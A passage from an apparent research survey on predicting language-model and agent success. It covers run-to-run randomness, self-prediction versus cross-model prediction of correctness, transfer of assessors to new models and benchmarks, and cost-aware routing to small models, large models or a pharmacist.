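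Whether a run succeeds depends partly on chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so about 37% of the tasks would have mixed results. Two attempts at a task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. With random sampling turned off, another agent's score on the whole benchmark still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% over ten runs.

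This randomness limits how well any assessor can do. For tau2-bench, which tests tool use in areas such as retail and telecoms, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated the AUROC of a predictor that knows each task's failure rate. The median over 18 combinations of agent and subject was 0.954. This is too high because the failure rate included the run being predicted. When they left that run out, the median was 0.855, which is probably too low because each task had only a few other runs. The best possible assessor would most likely score between the two.

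Estimates of difficulty can also save computation. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured how concentrated five reasoning models' token probabilities were. On average, this measure was better at showing which questions a model would tend to get right than at picking the right answer from several attempts at one question. They used the probabilities early in the reasoning to decide how many answers to sample, and those near the end to weight the answers in a vote. This method reached 79.5% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for a majority vote over 256 answers to every question, and used less than a fifth as many tokens.

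The defence does not apply to differences in the agents' strength. A hospital that has already chosen a model gains nothing from a predictor's ability to distinguish it from weaker models. Differences between benchmarks are more useful because some kinds of question are harder than others, but a short table of averages can supply that information. A trained assessor is therefore worth building only if it predicts better than the table.

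### Baselines a sound study needs

The right comparison depends on what a study claims:

| Claim | Baseline to beat |
|---|---|
| The assessor recognises hard instances in results from several models | Each model's average success rate |
| It recognises them within several benchmarks | Each model's average on each benchmark |
| It needs embeddings, activations or a large language model | The length of the input and simple word counts |
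| A monitor can tell that a run is going badly | A predictor that sees only the task |
| Stopping runs early saves computation | Choosing tasks by difficulty, with the same budget |

All the averages should come from the training data. A model's average on a new benchmark is not yet known, so the baseline has to use the model's results on other benchmarks.

A study should also compute the AUROC separately for each model on each benchmark and then average the results, or report rank correlations within benchmarks. Each pairing of model and benchmark needs enough failures, because AUROCs can otherwise be unstable, as in the 30-problem competition described earlier, where a model failed only twice. For monitors, researchers need repeated attempts by the same model at the same task, and they should measure the monitor after a fixed number of turns or tokens. Repeated attempts also let researchers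 estimate the highest AUROC an assessor could reach, given that chance partly determines whether an attempt succeeds. An assessor with an AUROC of 0.80 has little room to improve if that limit is 0.85, but much more if it is 0.95.

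## Whether a model knows more about its own success than an outsider does

Probes on a model's activations often predict its success better than predictors that use only the text of the question. This could mean the model contains information about itself that no outsider has, which researchers call privileged knowledge. But activations also encode the question in detail, and another model's activations might encode it just as well.

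To test for privileged knowledge, researchers record which questions model A answered correctly. They then train one predictor on top of A and another on top of model B, using the same method and the same labels. If A has privileged knowledge, the predictor built on A should forecast A's success better than the one built on B.

A might also win simply because it understands the questions better, but then it should beat B at forecasting B's success too. The test therefore has to run in both directions. If *S*(B→A) is the AUROC of a predictor built on B that forecasts A's success, the advantage of self-prediction is

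$$\Delta = \frac{S(A{\to}A) + S(B{\to}B)}{2} - \frac{S(A{\to}B) + S(B{\to}A)}{2}.$$

Each model appears once as predictor and once as target in both halves, so differences in general strength roughly cancel.

A self-predictor can look better than an outside predictor because it has seen the answer, because it represents the text better, or because it has access to the model's own state. Only the last of these counts as privileged knowledge.

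### Forecasts with the answer hidden

Xiao, Patil and colleagues ran this test with fine-tuned language models in *Generalized Correctness Models* (2026). They had ten open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, answer exam questions from MMLU or trivia questions from TriviaQA in their own words. Another language model graded the responses using the correct answers. This produced 18 sets of records.

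Each predictor learned from about 10,000 graded answers. It was given a question and the name of the target model, and asked whether that model would answer correctly. Its estimate was the probability it gave to "yes". The table shows AUROCs on about 3,500 other exam questions.

| Models A and B | A forecasts A | B forecasts A | B forecasts B | A forecasts B | Advantage Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
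| Qwen2.5-72B, Llama3-70B | 0.763 | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.753 | 0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B | 0.730 | 0.737 | 0.728 | 0.703 | 0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.756 | 0.714 | 0.005 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. All three pairs show an advantage for models predicting their own correctness, but it is too small to rule out chance. Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC for predicting its own correctness was 0.719 in one experiment and 0.730 in another, a difference about as large as the advantage. The first pair is the fairest comparison because its two models have the same number of layers and the same width, so fine-tuning should work about equally well on both.

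### Judgements with the answer shown

The results change when the predictor also reads the target model's response. Qwen2.5-72B judged Llama3-70B's answers with an AUROC of 0.875, while Llama3-70B judged its own with 0.788. Qwen has an advantage as a judge because it answers more of these questions correctly (83.5%, compared with 78.3%). But self-prediction was still worse after balancing for strength, with a Δ of −0.017 for this pair and −0.014 for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. This is probably because a model that gives a wrong answer tends to accept it when judging it, whereas a different model may not make the same mistake.

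Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, correctly judged 68.7% of its own answers. Its larger relative Gemma3-27B correctly judged 83.1% of the same answers.

Fine-tuning might have overwritten some private information, so Xiao and colleagues also compared five models without fine-tuning them. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of correctness for all five. It predicted Gemma3-4B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.587 when Gemma3-4B predicted its own.

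To measure how much the answer helps, they trained Qwen3-8B to predict Llama3.1-8B's success from different parts of the exchange. The table shows the AUROCs after training on Llama3.1-8B's results alone and after training on the results of eight models.

| What the predictor reads | One model's results | Eight models' results |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and the option chosen | 0.810 | 0.852 |
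| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

A predictor with no access to Llama3.1-8B's activations improved its AUROC by 0.12 when it could read the model's full response. GPT-3 had already answered when it slightly outperformed a random forest at predicting its own success on data wrangling, so its lead isn't evidence of privileged knowledge.

### What other models' results add

The general predictor in the last column did better on all eight target models than separate predictors trained on each model's results. When the predictors could read the answer, the general one had an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.825 for the separate ones. It even judged Qwen3-8B's answers better than a version of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own results (0.867 compared with 0.835).

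The general predictor had eight times as many records as each of the other predictors, so this comparison doesn't show that outsiders have an inherent advantage. Training length also accounts for some of the difference. When Xiao and colleagues trained both kinds of predictor until more training stopped helping, the general predictor's lead on Llama3.1-8B fell from 0.033 to 0.018.

They then tested the general predictor on two models whose results it had never seen, again with the answers shown. On Phi-3-mini, its AUROC was 0.876 and its calibration error was 0.017. A predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own results scored 0.853 and 0.026. On Qwen3-32B, the two predictors had almost the same AUROC, and the general predictor was slightly less well calibrated (0.029 compared with 0.022).

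When trained only on exam questions, the general predictor ranked trivia answers as well as a predictor trained on trivia did, but its calibration error was higher, at 0.105 compared with 0.023. Recalibrating it with 5% of the trivia data reduced the error to 0.031.

### Questions on which two models differ

Privileged knowledge can only help with whatever is specific to one model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) estimates this specific share for models' behaviour as

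$$1 - \left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2,$$

where *r* is the correlation between one model's behaviour and the average of the others, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If *r* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.9, only about 21% of the reliable variation is specific to the model. The formula gives an upper limit, since a model may be unable to report some of its own peculiarities.

Models also tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of open models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A predictor built on model B can therefore forecast model A's success fairly well by detecting whether B will succeed, which could hide any signal about A's success that is found only in A.

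Researchers trained linear probes to predict whether three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters would answer questions correctly. The probes used activations from the end of the question. On the full test sets, a model's own activations generally predicted its success no better than another model's did. On factual questions, Gemma-2-9B's own activations predicted its success better, but they were usually also the best outside predictor of the other models' success, so Gemma probably just represents questions better.

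Next, they tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, each model's own activations now predicted its success better than the other models' activations did. This advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew towards the later ones, as one would expect if it came from retrieving facts. There was no advantage in mathematics. A 32-billion-parameter model gave similar results, except that it had no advantage on one of the three factual datasets.

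On factual questions, self-prediction closes about 5% of the gap between an outside predictor's AUROC and a perfect one, which is mostly a gain of 0.015 to 0.035. The published figures also imply that self-prediction's AUROC was only about 0.5 to 0.6 on these questions, so even a model's own activations were a weak guide to whether it would answer correctly.

This test also puts the outsider at a disadvantage. Suppose models A and B each contain a perfect private signal of their own success, and they both succeed or both fail on 80% of questions. Using B's signal to predict A's success would give the right answer on that 80% and the wrong answer on the rest. On the questions where the models differ, A's signal would have an AUROC of 1 and B's would have an AUROC of 0. The gap that Ashuach and colleagues found is good evidence that private signals exist, but it overstates how much better self-prediction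 would be on ordinary questions.

### What a private signal could consist of

The experiment by Yax and colleagues suggests one candidate. Before training, the confidence their ten models stated had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After fine-tuning with a probe, the correlation was 0.73. They then asked what the trained estimates were tracking, and compared accuracy with output consistency:

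$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}.$$

Here *M* is the number of answer options, and *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities over those options, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. *C* is 1 if the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 if it spreads the probability evenly across all of them.

The estimates tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data and consistency on more distant ones. For Qwen3.5-9B on new medical topics, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Yax and colleagues compare tracking accuracy to what an outside observer could learn from a record of results. Consistency, which is a property of the model's own state, was the signal that carried over to new subjects.

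Consistency is also a limited signal. If a model has learned a wrong drug dose from a common error in its training text, it may give that dose every time, and the estimate will be high even though the dose is wrong. Yax and colleagues didn't train an outside model on the same labels, so we can't tell from their results whether an outsider could also have predicted the consistency.

### Forecasts that models state in words

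In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. If models know their own strengths, a model that says it can answer a question should do better on it than a model that says it can't. The relationship was very weak. On general-knowledge questions the rank correlation was 0.037, and it disappeared between models of similar overall accuracy.

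On one set of mathematics problems, models' advantage in predicting their own success remained, but it came from pairing reasoning models with models that don't reason. The reasoning models often solved the problem before saying whether they could.

Moran and Whiting also compared a model's own forecast, averaged over 20 attempts, with the average forecast of all the models. The group average predicted the model's success better in six of seven comparisons and about equally well in the seventh. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROCs were 0.750 for the group average and 0.622 for the model's own forecast. However, averaging many models' forecasts cancels some of their errors, so a group can beat a single model even if that model has some private information.

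*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports an experiment in which models estimated their chance of success on 1,140 Python tasks. Hidden reasoning was turned off so that the models couldn't solve the tasks before giving their estimates. All the models were overconfident, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. The experiment had no outside predictor, so it measures how good the models' self-assessment is but doesn't test whether they know more about their own success than an outsider does.

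In a second experiment, models could accept or decline nine coding jobs in a row, earning $1 for a success and losing $1 for a failure. The researchers chose the jobs so that each model could do half of them. Even on the ninth job, when they could see their earlier results, all the models still predicted success more than half the time. Some models earned much more by the end, mainly by declining more jobs rather than by choosing better ones. An outsider who predicted a 50% chance of success for every job would have been better calibrated.

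### Predicting behaviour instead of success

The comparison of self-prediction with cross-prediction, where one model predicts another's behaviour, comes from research on whether models can predict their own behaviour. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained on their own behaviour predicted it better than other models did, but not when predicting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models also failed to predict some properties of long responses.

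Later results conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about each other's behaviour, and each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanation of its answer helped others predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, even when that model was stronger.

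Even if models were clearly better than outsiders at predicting their own answers, that would not settle whether they can predict their own success. For example, a model could predict exactly which dose it will state without any information about whether that dose is correct.

### Practical differences

A hospital that can't read a closed model's activations could run the same questions through an open model and train a probe on the open model's activations, using the closed model's graded answers as labels.

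Training can change how confident a model sounds without changing what it can do. Moran and Whiting found that models that often said yes on one benchmark tended to do so on others, with a typical correlation of about 0.5. They suggest that training on problems with checkable answers encourages overconfidence, since expressing doubt earns as little reward as a wrong answer.

When the model changes, probes on its activations need new graded answers, just as outside predictors do. Only forecasts the model can give without further training avoid this. The general predictor's results on Phi-3-mini suggest that other models' records can sometimes replace new graded answers, at least when the predictor can read the answer.

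### Which comparisons are like for like

A fair test gives both predictors the same questions, labels and amount of training data, and has both make their estimates before the target model answers. It also runs in both directions. Few of the comparisons meet these conditions:

| Comparison | What differs apart from access to the model |
|---|---|
| GPT-3's confidence and a random forest | GPT-3 had already answered |
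| Probe on activations and assessor with embeddings | How well each represents the text |
| General predictor and one trained on its own results | The general one had eight times as many records |
| One model's stated forecast and the group's | The group combines many judgements |
| Two fine-tuned models, answer hidden | General strength, which roughly cancels in both directions |
| Probes on two models, all questions | General strength, as above |
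| Probes on two models, only questions where they differ | The outsider's own private signal misleads it |

In the two fair comparisons, self-prediction had an advantage of about 0.01 in AUROC or none at all. With the answer hidden, adding seven other models' results raised the AUROC for Llama3.1-8B by 0.046. A hospital that wants better forecasts is therefore likely to gain more from additional test results than from access to the model's activations. The evidence from activations and fine-tuning comes from open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and only the developers of closed models could run the same tests on those models.

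## Whether predictions hold for new models and new benchmarks

More test results help a hospital only if they still apply to the model it uses and the questions its staff ask, and both change over time. Researchers therefore test assessors in four situations, depending on whether the training data cover the subject model, the benchmark, both or neither:

| Subject model | Familiar benchmark | New benchmark |
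|---|---|---|
| In the training data | The nurse asks the usual model another drug question | She asks the usual model about hospital billing |
| New | The hospital changes its model, and she asks a drug question | The hospital changes its model, and she asks about billing |

Predicting success is easiest when the model and the benchmark are both familiar, because the assessor has data on how that model does on very similar questions. Most of the AUROCs in earlier sections come from tests of this kind.

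### Why each change makes prediction harder

A new benchmark changes P(*x*), the mix of inputs *x*. Statisticians call this covariate shift. A new model changes P(success | *x*), the chance of success on a given input, and they call this concept shift.

When only the inputs change, the old records are still correct, but few of them may resemble the new questions. A model's results on questions about drug doses, for example, are little help in predicting how it will do on questions about billing. Users can often spot this problem before grading any answers, for example by checking whether the new questions' embeddings are far from those in the training data.

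When only the model changes, the questions look the same, so users have to grade some of the new model's answers to find out whether the assessor still works. If the new model is better at everything, the old assessor may still rank the questions correctly, and recalibration can raise its probabilities. But if the old model failed mostly at arithmetic, while the new one uses a calculator and fails mostly on questions about rare drugs, the old ranking is wrong and recalibration can't fix it.

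A new benchmark can also change how an assessor's features relate to success, even if the model stays the same. Long questions may be hard on one benchmark because they involve several steps, and easy on another because they include a passage with the answer. An assessor that learned to predict failure on long questions from the first benchmark could then do worse than chance on the second. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) describes a predictor that did worse than chance. It gave higher estimates to questions that resembled entries in a knowledge base, but harder subjects such as law tended to have closer matches, so its AUROC was 0.41 to 0.43.

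If the model and the benchmark are both new, nobody has results for that model on that kind of question. The assessor has to combine the model's results on old questions with the text of the new ones, and either can lead to a wrong prediction.

### Describing a new model by its results on 100 questions

*100 instances is all you need* tests assessors in all four situations. Its main aim is to predict a new model's success without first running the model on thousands of questions.

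The researchers used two collections of test results. The first was HELM-Lite, a public collection, from which they took the results of 30 models from several companies on 4,285 questions about subjects including mathematics, law and medicine. They assembled the second, KindsOfReasoning, from 22 existing data sets and ran 14 OpenAI models on its 37,529 questions.

The new models were chosen to differ substantially from the ones in the training data. For HELM-Lite, the training set had 18 models and the test set had eight from Anthropic and Meta. For KindsOfReasoning, the training set had eight GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models and the test set had four versions of GPT-4. The remaining models were used for validation, to choose between versions of the method.

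The most successful versions mostly worked like this:

1. Choose 100 reference questions from the training questions.
2. Record which of the 100 each earlier model got right. This list of 100 ones and zeros is the model's description.
3. Describe each training question by how similar its embedding is to the embedding of each reference question.
4. Train a classifier on both lists to predict whether a given model answers a given question correctly.
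5. Run the new model on the 100 reference questions and grade its answers, which gives its description.
6. Give the classifier this description and the similarities for a new question.

Suppose the nurse's new question closely resembles two reference questions about children's doses, and the new model got both wrong. The classifier can learn that failures on similar reference questions make another failure likely, but only if it combines each reference question's similarity with the model's result on that question.

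#### How they chose the reference questions

One method grouped the training questions into clusters and took the question nearest the centre of each. Another used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors that explain the data, and picked the questions most strongly related to each factor. The researchers applied both methods to three descriptions of the questions: their embeddings, the list of earlier models that got them right, and their demands as estimated with item response theory. They also tried random sets, and the best of 20 random sets.

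Choosing the reference questions carefully had no consistent advantage over choosing them at random. The researchers split the questions into training and test sets in nine ways, and random reference sets performed best on the validation data in four of those splits. In one of the four, the top performer was the best of 20 random sets. Performance stopped improving at around 100 reference questions.

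#### How much the 100 questions save

On familiar kinds of question, this method was usually only slightly worse than a model-specific assessor. For KindsOfReasoning, the model-specific assessor needed results on 26,270 questions for training and validation, compared with 100 for this method.

The method reduces grading by less than this suggests, because training the model-specific assessor on a random 3,000 questions from KindsOfReasoning usually changed its AUROC little. The method therefore replaces perhaps 3,000 graded answers with 100, which is still a large reduction for somebody who has to test a new model every few months. It also needs complete results from the earlier models, so it is most useful to organisations that have kept them.

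The researchers compared the assessor with two simpler ones. One was trained only on the new model's 100 results. The other used only the earlier models' results, pooled as if they came from a single model. On familiar kinds of question, the full assessor nearly always did at least as well as either simpler one, which suggests that both sources of information help.

#### The drop on new kinds of question

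The researchers then held out whole kinds of questions, such as arithmetic or law. Predictions generally got worse, and no method was consistently best. On four of the seven held-out sets, at least one of the two simpler assessors beat the full method.

The model-specific assessor also did poorly on several of these sets, even though it was trained on thousands of results from the same model. The poor predictions were therefore due more to the new questions than to the new models.

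The researchers suggest that either their embeddings miss a general pattern in the models' failures or the models' randomness limits how predictable they are. The first explanation seems more likely, because the researchers turned off random sampling, which leaves only slight variation between attempts, and the same models were more predictable on familiar questions. In *General Scales*, ratings of each question's demands also carried over to new benchmarks much better than averaged word embeddings did.

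Overfitting probably contributed. The researchers chose their classifiers and features using validation questions of the same kinds as the training questions, which favours methods that rely on peculiarities of those questions. An assessor trained on only 100 of the new model's results sometimes beat the one trained on all of them. Simpler features such as averaged word embeddings often did better than the OpenAI embeddings, although they had done worse on familiar questions. The researchers note that choosing the method using a different kind of question might help.

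The results on arithmetic are another reason for caution. The researchers considered success reasonably predictable on only a few held-out sets, including this one, but the version with randomly chosen reference questions had an AUROC below 0.4. The reference questions may not be the cause, because the researchers picked that version's classifier and features separately. Still, one reasonable set of choices gave useful predictions and another did worse than guessing, and a user couldn't have told them apart without graded answers to the new questions.

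The only metric was AUROC, so the results don't show whether the predicted probabilities for a new model were accurate. This matters most when the new model is much stronger than the earlier ones, as GPT-4 was.

### Learned descriptions of models

*EmbedLLM* learns each model's description instead of using a list of results. It gives model *m* a short list of numbers *v*, converts the embedding of each question into a list *q* of the same length, and predicts

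$$\hat{p} = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k\, v_{mk}\, q_k\Big),$$

where σ is the logistic function. Training adjusts the models' numbers, the conversion of the embeddings and the weights *w* together, so that the predictions fit past results. If the third number came to represent mathematics, a model with a high value there would do well on questions that also had a high value. Unlike a single scale of ability and difficulty, this can represent two models that are each better on different questions.

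On new questions from familiar benchmarks, the method correctly predicted 74.1% of the results, compared with 71.5% for a nearest-neighbour method. Its accuracy rose from 64.4% with 1,000 training questions to 73.3% with 5,000, and using all 29,000 or so added less than one point.

A new model has no list of numbers yet, so adding the model means training again. One could keep everything else fixed and fit only the new model's numbers to a small set of its results, but the study does not test predictions on single questions for unseen models.

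The paper does test predictions on new benchmarks, but only for average scores. The researchers learned the models' numbers from nine of the ten benchmarks, then used some models' average scores on the remaining one to fit a formula that predicted the other models' averages. They repeated this with 100 random divisions of the models for each benchmark. On seven benchmarks, the predicted and actual rankings had a statistically significant correlation in at least 93 of the 100 divisions. On the other three, this happened 10, 6 and 3 times, and about 5 would be expected by chance. One of the three was GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and adding results from other benchmarks made the predictions for it worse. The researchers attribute this to skill on easier questions not carrying over to very hard ones.

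### Error rates on clusters of prompts

Adding a model is easier with the method that Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, developed for routers. They group a large set of ungraded prompts into clusters by their embeddings. They then run each new model on a smaller graded set and record its error rate in every cluster. To predict whether the model will fail on a new prompt, the router finds the nearest cluster and uses the model's error rate there:

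$$\hat{e}(x, m) = \frac{\text{errors by model } m \text{ in the cluster of } x}{\text{graded prompts in the cluster of } x}.$$

The method works well if the prompts in a cluster are about equally hard for the model. If a cluster contains both easy and hard questions about children's doses, the method gives them all the same estimate. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove a limit on how many more errors the router makes than the best possible router. The limit is set by how far each prompt's chance of failure can be from its cluster's average.

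In one test of the method, a random third of the 112 models in the *EmbedLLM* data were set aside as new models. A router that used the new models' error rates did almost as well as one that had trained on those models' results. The method gave the best balance of accuracy and cost in most of the other comparisons.

This is weaker evidence of transfer between models than it appears. The version with the best results predicts a new model's success from that model's own graded answers, and uses the earlier models' results only to choose the number of clusters. It is therefore closer to a simple model-specific assessor than to one that learns from other models. Each new model was graded on a tenth of the data, or about 3,600 questions if the full set was used. With 40 clusters, that would give an average of 90 questions per cluster, enough to estimate an error rate of 50% to within about 10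 percentage points. Grading only 100 questions would give two or three per cluster, which is far too few.

Dividing the models at random also makes the test easier for any method that learns from other models, because closely related models may be split between the training and test data. For example, the data include two versions of Vicuna-13B that differ in how much text they can process at once.

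#### A new kind of question for familiar models

In a separate test, Jitkrittum and colleagues built routers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one, and tested them on the *EmbedLLM* questions. The 26 models were the same in both. The table shows the highest accuracy each router reached at any cost:

| Router | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ignores the prompt | 51.9% |
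| Nearest neighbours | 52.1% |
| Clusters of embeddings | 54.5% |
| Clusters based on seven attributes | 55.8% |

The attributes are yes-or-no facts about what makes a prompt hard, as judged by a Google language model. They describe a prompt in far less detail than the 768 numbers in an embedding, but they transferred better to the new questions, as the demand levels in *General Scales* did. The router with attributes was the only one to match the most accurate single model, and it reduced the cost by only 3%. These modest results may not be due only to the new questions, because the test also changed the measure of success from user preference to correctness.

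For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* recommends training a router only when the questions are known and stable, the routing decision has to be made before the model answers, and the router won't have to work on other data sets. Otherwise it recommends using the token probabilities of the finished answer, which requires running the model but no training.

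### Later tests on new models

Several studies from 2026 examine how little information a router needs about a new model. *LatentRouter* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, left one model out of the router's training and then described it by its results on a small set of examples.

| Graded examples from the new model | Router's average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.771 |
| 16 | 0.781 |
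| 64 | 0.789 |
| 128 | 0.793 |
| All available | 0.801 |

The first 64 examples produced 60% of the possible improvement. This agrees with the finding that about 100 reference questions are enough, but the score measures the whole router's performance, and only one of its models was new. Poor predictions for that model would affect the score only on prompts where they changed the router's choice.

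*RouteProfile* (2026) describes a test in which the router had no results from the new model. The researchers trained the router, then added a Mistral model using only public information about it. They measured the share of all prompts that were both sent to the new model and answered correctly by it. A router that sent every prompt to a strong new model would also score high, so this measure can't show whether the router can identify which prompts suit that model.

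Other routers use item response theory and predict the difficulty of each new prompt. *Breaking Model Lock-in* (2026) predicts difficulty from the prompt's embedding and 11 measures of its language, such as readability.

#### From older models to newer ones

Checking whether an assessor will work on the next model released requires training it on data from models released before a certain date and testing it on later ones. Such tests are hard to find. The prediction of GPT-4's success from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 comes close, but it separates the models by generation rather than release date, so one GPT-3.5 version in the training data dates from November 2023, several months after two of the GPT-4 versions in the test. These models are also old now, and none was trained to reason at length before answering.

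*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) gives an indirect reason to expect old records to lose value. It reports that language models predict text less well the further its date is from their training data, especially when the text is newer. The paper suggests that recent evaluations may be a better guide to the next models than older evaluations are. It concerns language models rather than assessors, so whether an assessor should give more weight to recent records remains open.

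### Familiar and unfamiliar performance compared

The table gives one result from each study that compares familiar and unfamiliar conditions. If a study has several predictors, the table shows one that did well or that earlier sections describe in detail.

| Study | What is new | Measure | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues, trained on trivia | Kind of question | AUROC | 0.864 | 0.606 to 0.928 |
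| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, probes | Kind of question | AUROC | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.84 |
| *General Scales*, demand levels | Benchmark | AUROC | 0.839 | 0.747 |
| Ge and colleagues, SWE-bench Pro | Benchmark | AUROC | 0.763 | 0.696 |
| Krsteski and Meyer, all features | Benchmark | Rank correlation | 0.399 | 0.225 |
| Xiao and colleagues, answer shown | Model | AUROC | 0.866 | 0.876 |
| *LatentRouter*, no graded examples | Model | Router's score | 0.801 | 0.771 |
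| Jitkrittum and colleagues, *EmbedLLM* data | Model | Accuracy for a given cost | Router trained on the models | Almost as good |
| *100 instances is all you need* | Benchmark, with new models throughout | AUROC | Close to a model-specific assessor | Usually lower, with no method consistently best |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, even where they use the same measure, because the studies predict different models on different questions. The new questions are also further from the old ones in some studies than in others. For example, the birth years of notable people are much closer to trivia than mathematics is. Xiao and colleagues' predictor could read the answers, which makes prediction easier. Its score is slightly higher for the unfamiliar model only because that score is for Phi-3-mini alone, while the score for familiar models is an average over eight.

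The size of the drop can also mislead about how much worse a predictor gets at recognising hard tasks. Ge and colleagues pooled the results of many agents, so their AUROCs partly reflect differences in the agents' strength. On SWE-bench Pro, their AUROC fell by 0.067 when the benchmark was new, but the baseline that used only the agents' average success rates fell by more, from 0.656 to 0.571, so their lead over it grew slightly, from 0.107 to 0.125. Most of the drop seems to come from having less information about how strong each agent would be on the new benchmark, rather than from being worse at recognising hard tasks.

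## What predictions are worth in routing and rejection

An assessor with mediocre scores can still be useful if its predictions lead to better decisions than people would make without them. Suppose a hospital can send each question to a small model, a large model or a pharmacist. It needs a rule that weighs each option's chance of success against its cost.

### Choosing the option with the highest expected value

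Let *V* be the value of a correct answer in dollars, and suppose for now that a wrong answer is worth nothing. If option *i* succeeds with probability *p* and costs *c*, its expected value is *Vp* − *c*, so the hospital should choose

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(V p_i - c_i).$$

The router by Lugoloobi and colleagues used this rule in another form, with a weight on cost that corresponds to 1/*V*. The table shows the rule applied to an easy question and a hard one when a correct answer is worth $0.10.

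| Question | Model | Chance of success | Cost | *Vp* − *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small | 0.70 | $0.001 | $0.069 |
| Easy | Large | 0.85 | $0.02 | $0.065 |
| Hard | Small | 0.20 | $0.001 | $0.019 |
| Hard | Large | 0.60 | $0.02 | $0.040 |

The small model is the better choice for the easy question and the large model for the hard one. If an assessor wrongly gives the small model a 0.50 chance of answering the hard question correctly, the small model's apparent value rises to $0.049 and the router picks it. This mistake lowers the hospital's expected value by $0.021, from $0.040 to $0.019.

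Only the gap between the two probabilities matters here. The large model costs $0.019 more, so it is worth using when its chance of success is at least 0.19 higher. On the hard question, the assessor would have to overestimate the small model by more than 0.21 to change the choice. On the easy question, underestimating the small model by just over 0.04 would change it, but the mistake costs only $0.004. A router can therefore tolerate a lot of error, much as SATzilla could. The choice also depends on how much a correct answer is worth. At $1, the large model is the better choice for both questions, and at $100, the hospital should use whichever model is more likely to be right.

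Rejection adds the pharmacist as another option. If she is always right and costs $0.05 per question, her value is $0.05. She should take the hard question, because the large model's value there is $0.040, and leave the easy one to the small model. If every wrong answer also does $0.20 of harm, the two models' values on the easy question fall to $0.009 and $0.035, and she should take the easy question too.

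Rejection depends more on calibration than routing does. If an assessor overestimates both models by 0.15 on the hard question, the router still ranks the large model above the small one. But the large model now appears to be worth $0.055, so the question never reaches the pharmacist. The forest in the data-wrangling study made the opposite error, with estimates that were too low for the questions it rejected.

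### Learning from preferences

Some routers predict which model's answer a user will prefer, rather than whether an answer will be correct. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, trained such routers on 65,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Each router estimates the probability that a user would prefer a strong model's answer to a weak model's, and uses the strong model when this probability reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold saves money.

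They tested the routers with GPT-4 as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B, which cost about a hundredth as much, as the weak one. On MT Bench, a set of 160 open-ended questions graded by a language model, the best router recovered half of the quality gap between the two models while sending 13.4% of the questions to GPT-4. Random choice had to send 49% to recover as much. The reported 3.66-fold saving is the ratio of these percentages, so it is relative to random choice at equal quality. The router's training data included about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4.

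On exam questions and school mathematics, routers trained only on the Chatbot Arena data did about as well as random choice. After about 1,500 exam questions with known answers were added to the training data, recovering half of the gap required sending 35% of exam questions to GPT-4, compared with 50% for random choice. On MT Bench, the same routers also worked for two new pairs of models without retraining, which suggests that they had learned something general about which requests need a strong model.

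Predicting which answer users will prefer is reasonable for a chat service that wants satisfied users. It is less suitable for the hospital, because users can prefer one answer when both are wrong, and a router's preference predictions don't show when to call the pharmacist instead.

### Running the cheap model first

A cascade runs the small model, checks its answer and calls the large model only if the answer fails, so it relies on verification instead of a forecast. *RouteLLM* describes two early examples. FrugalGPT queries models in sequence until one gives a reliable answer, and AutoMix has the small model verify its own answer.

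The earlier example shows when this pays. Suppose the large model can answer everything the small one can, and a free check catches every wrong answer. On the hard question, the small model fails 80% of the time, so the average cost is $0.001 + 0.8 × $0.02, or $0.017. The chance of success is 0.60, so the cascade is worth $0.043, slightly more than the $0.040 from going straight to the large model. But if the check misses half of the wrong answers, the chance of success falls to 0.40 and the value to $0.031. A cascade also makes users wait for two models on the questions that need both. (Stopping an agent's run early raises a similar question about what to do with a partial result.)

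### The baseline a router has to beat

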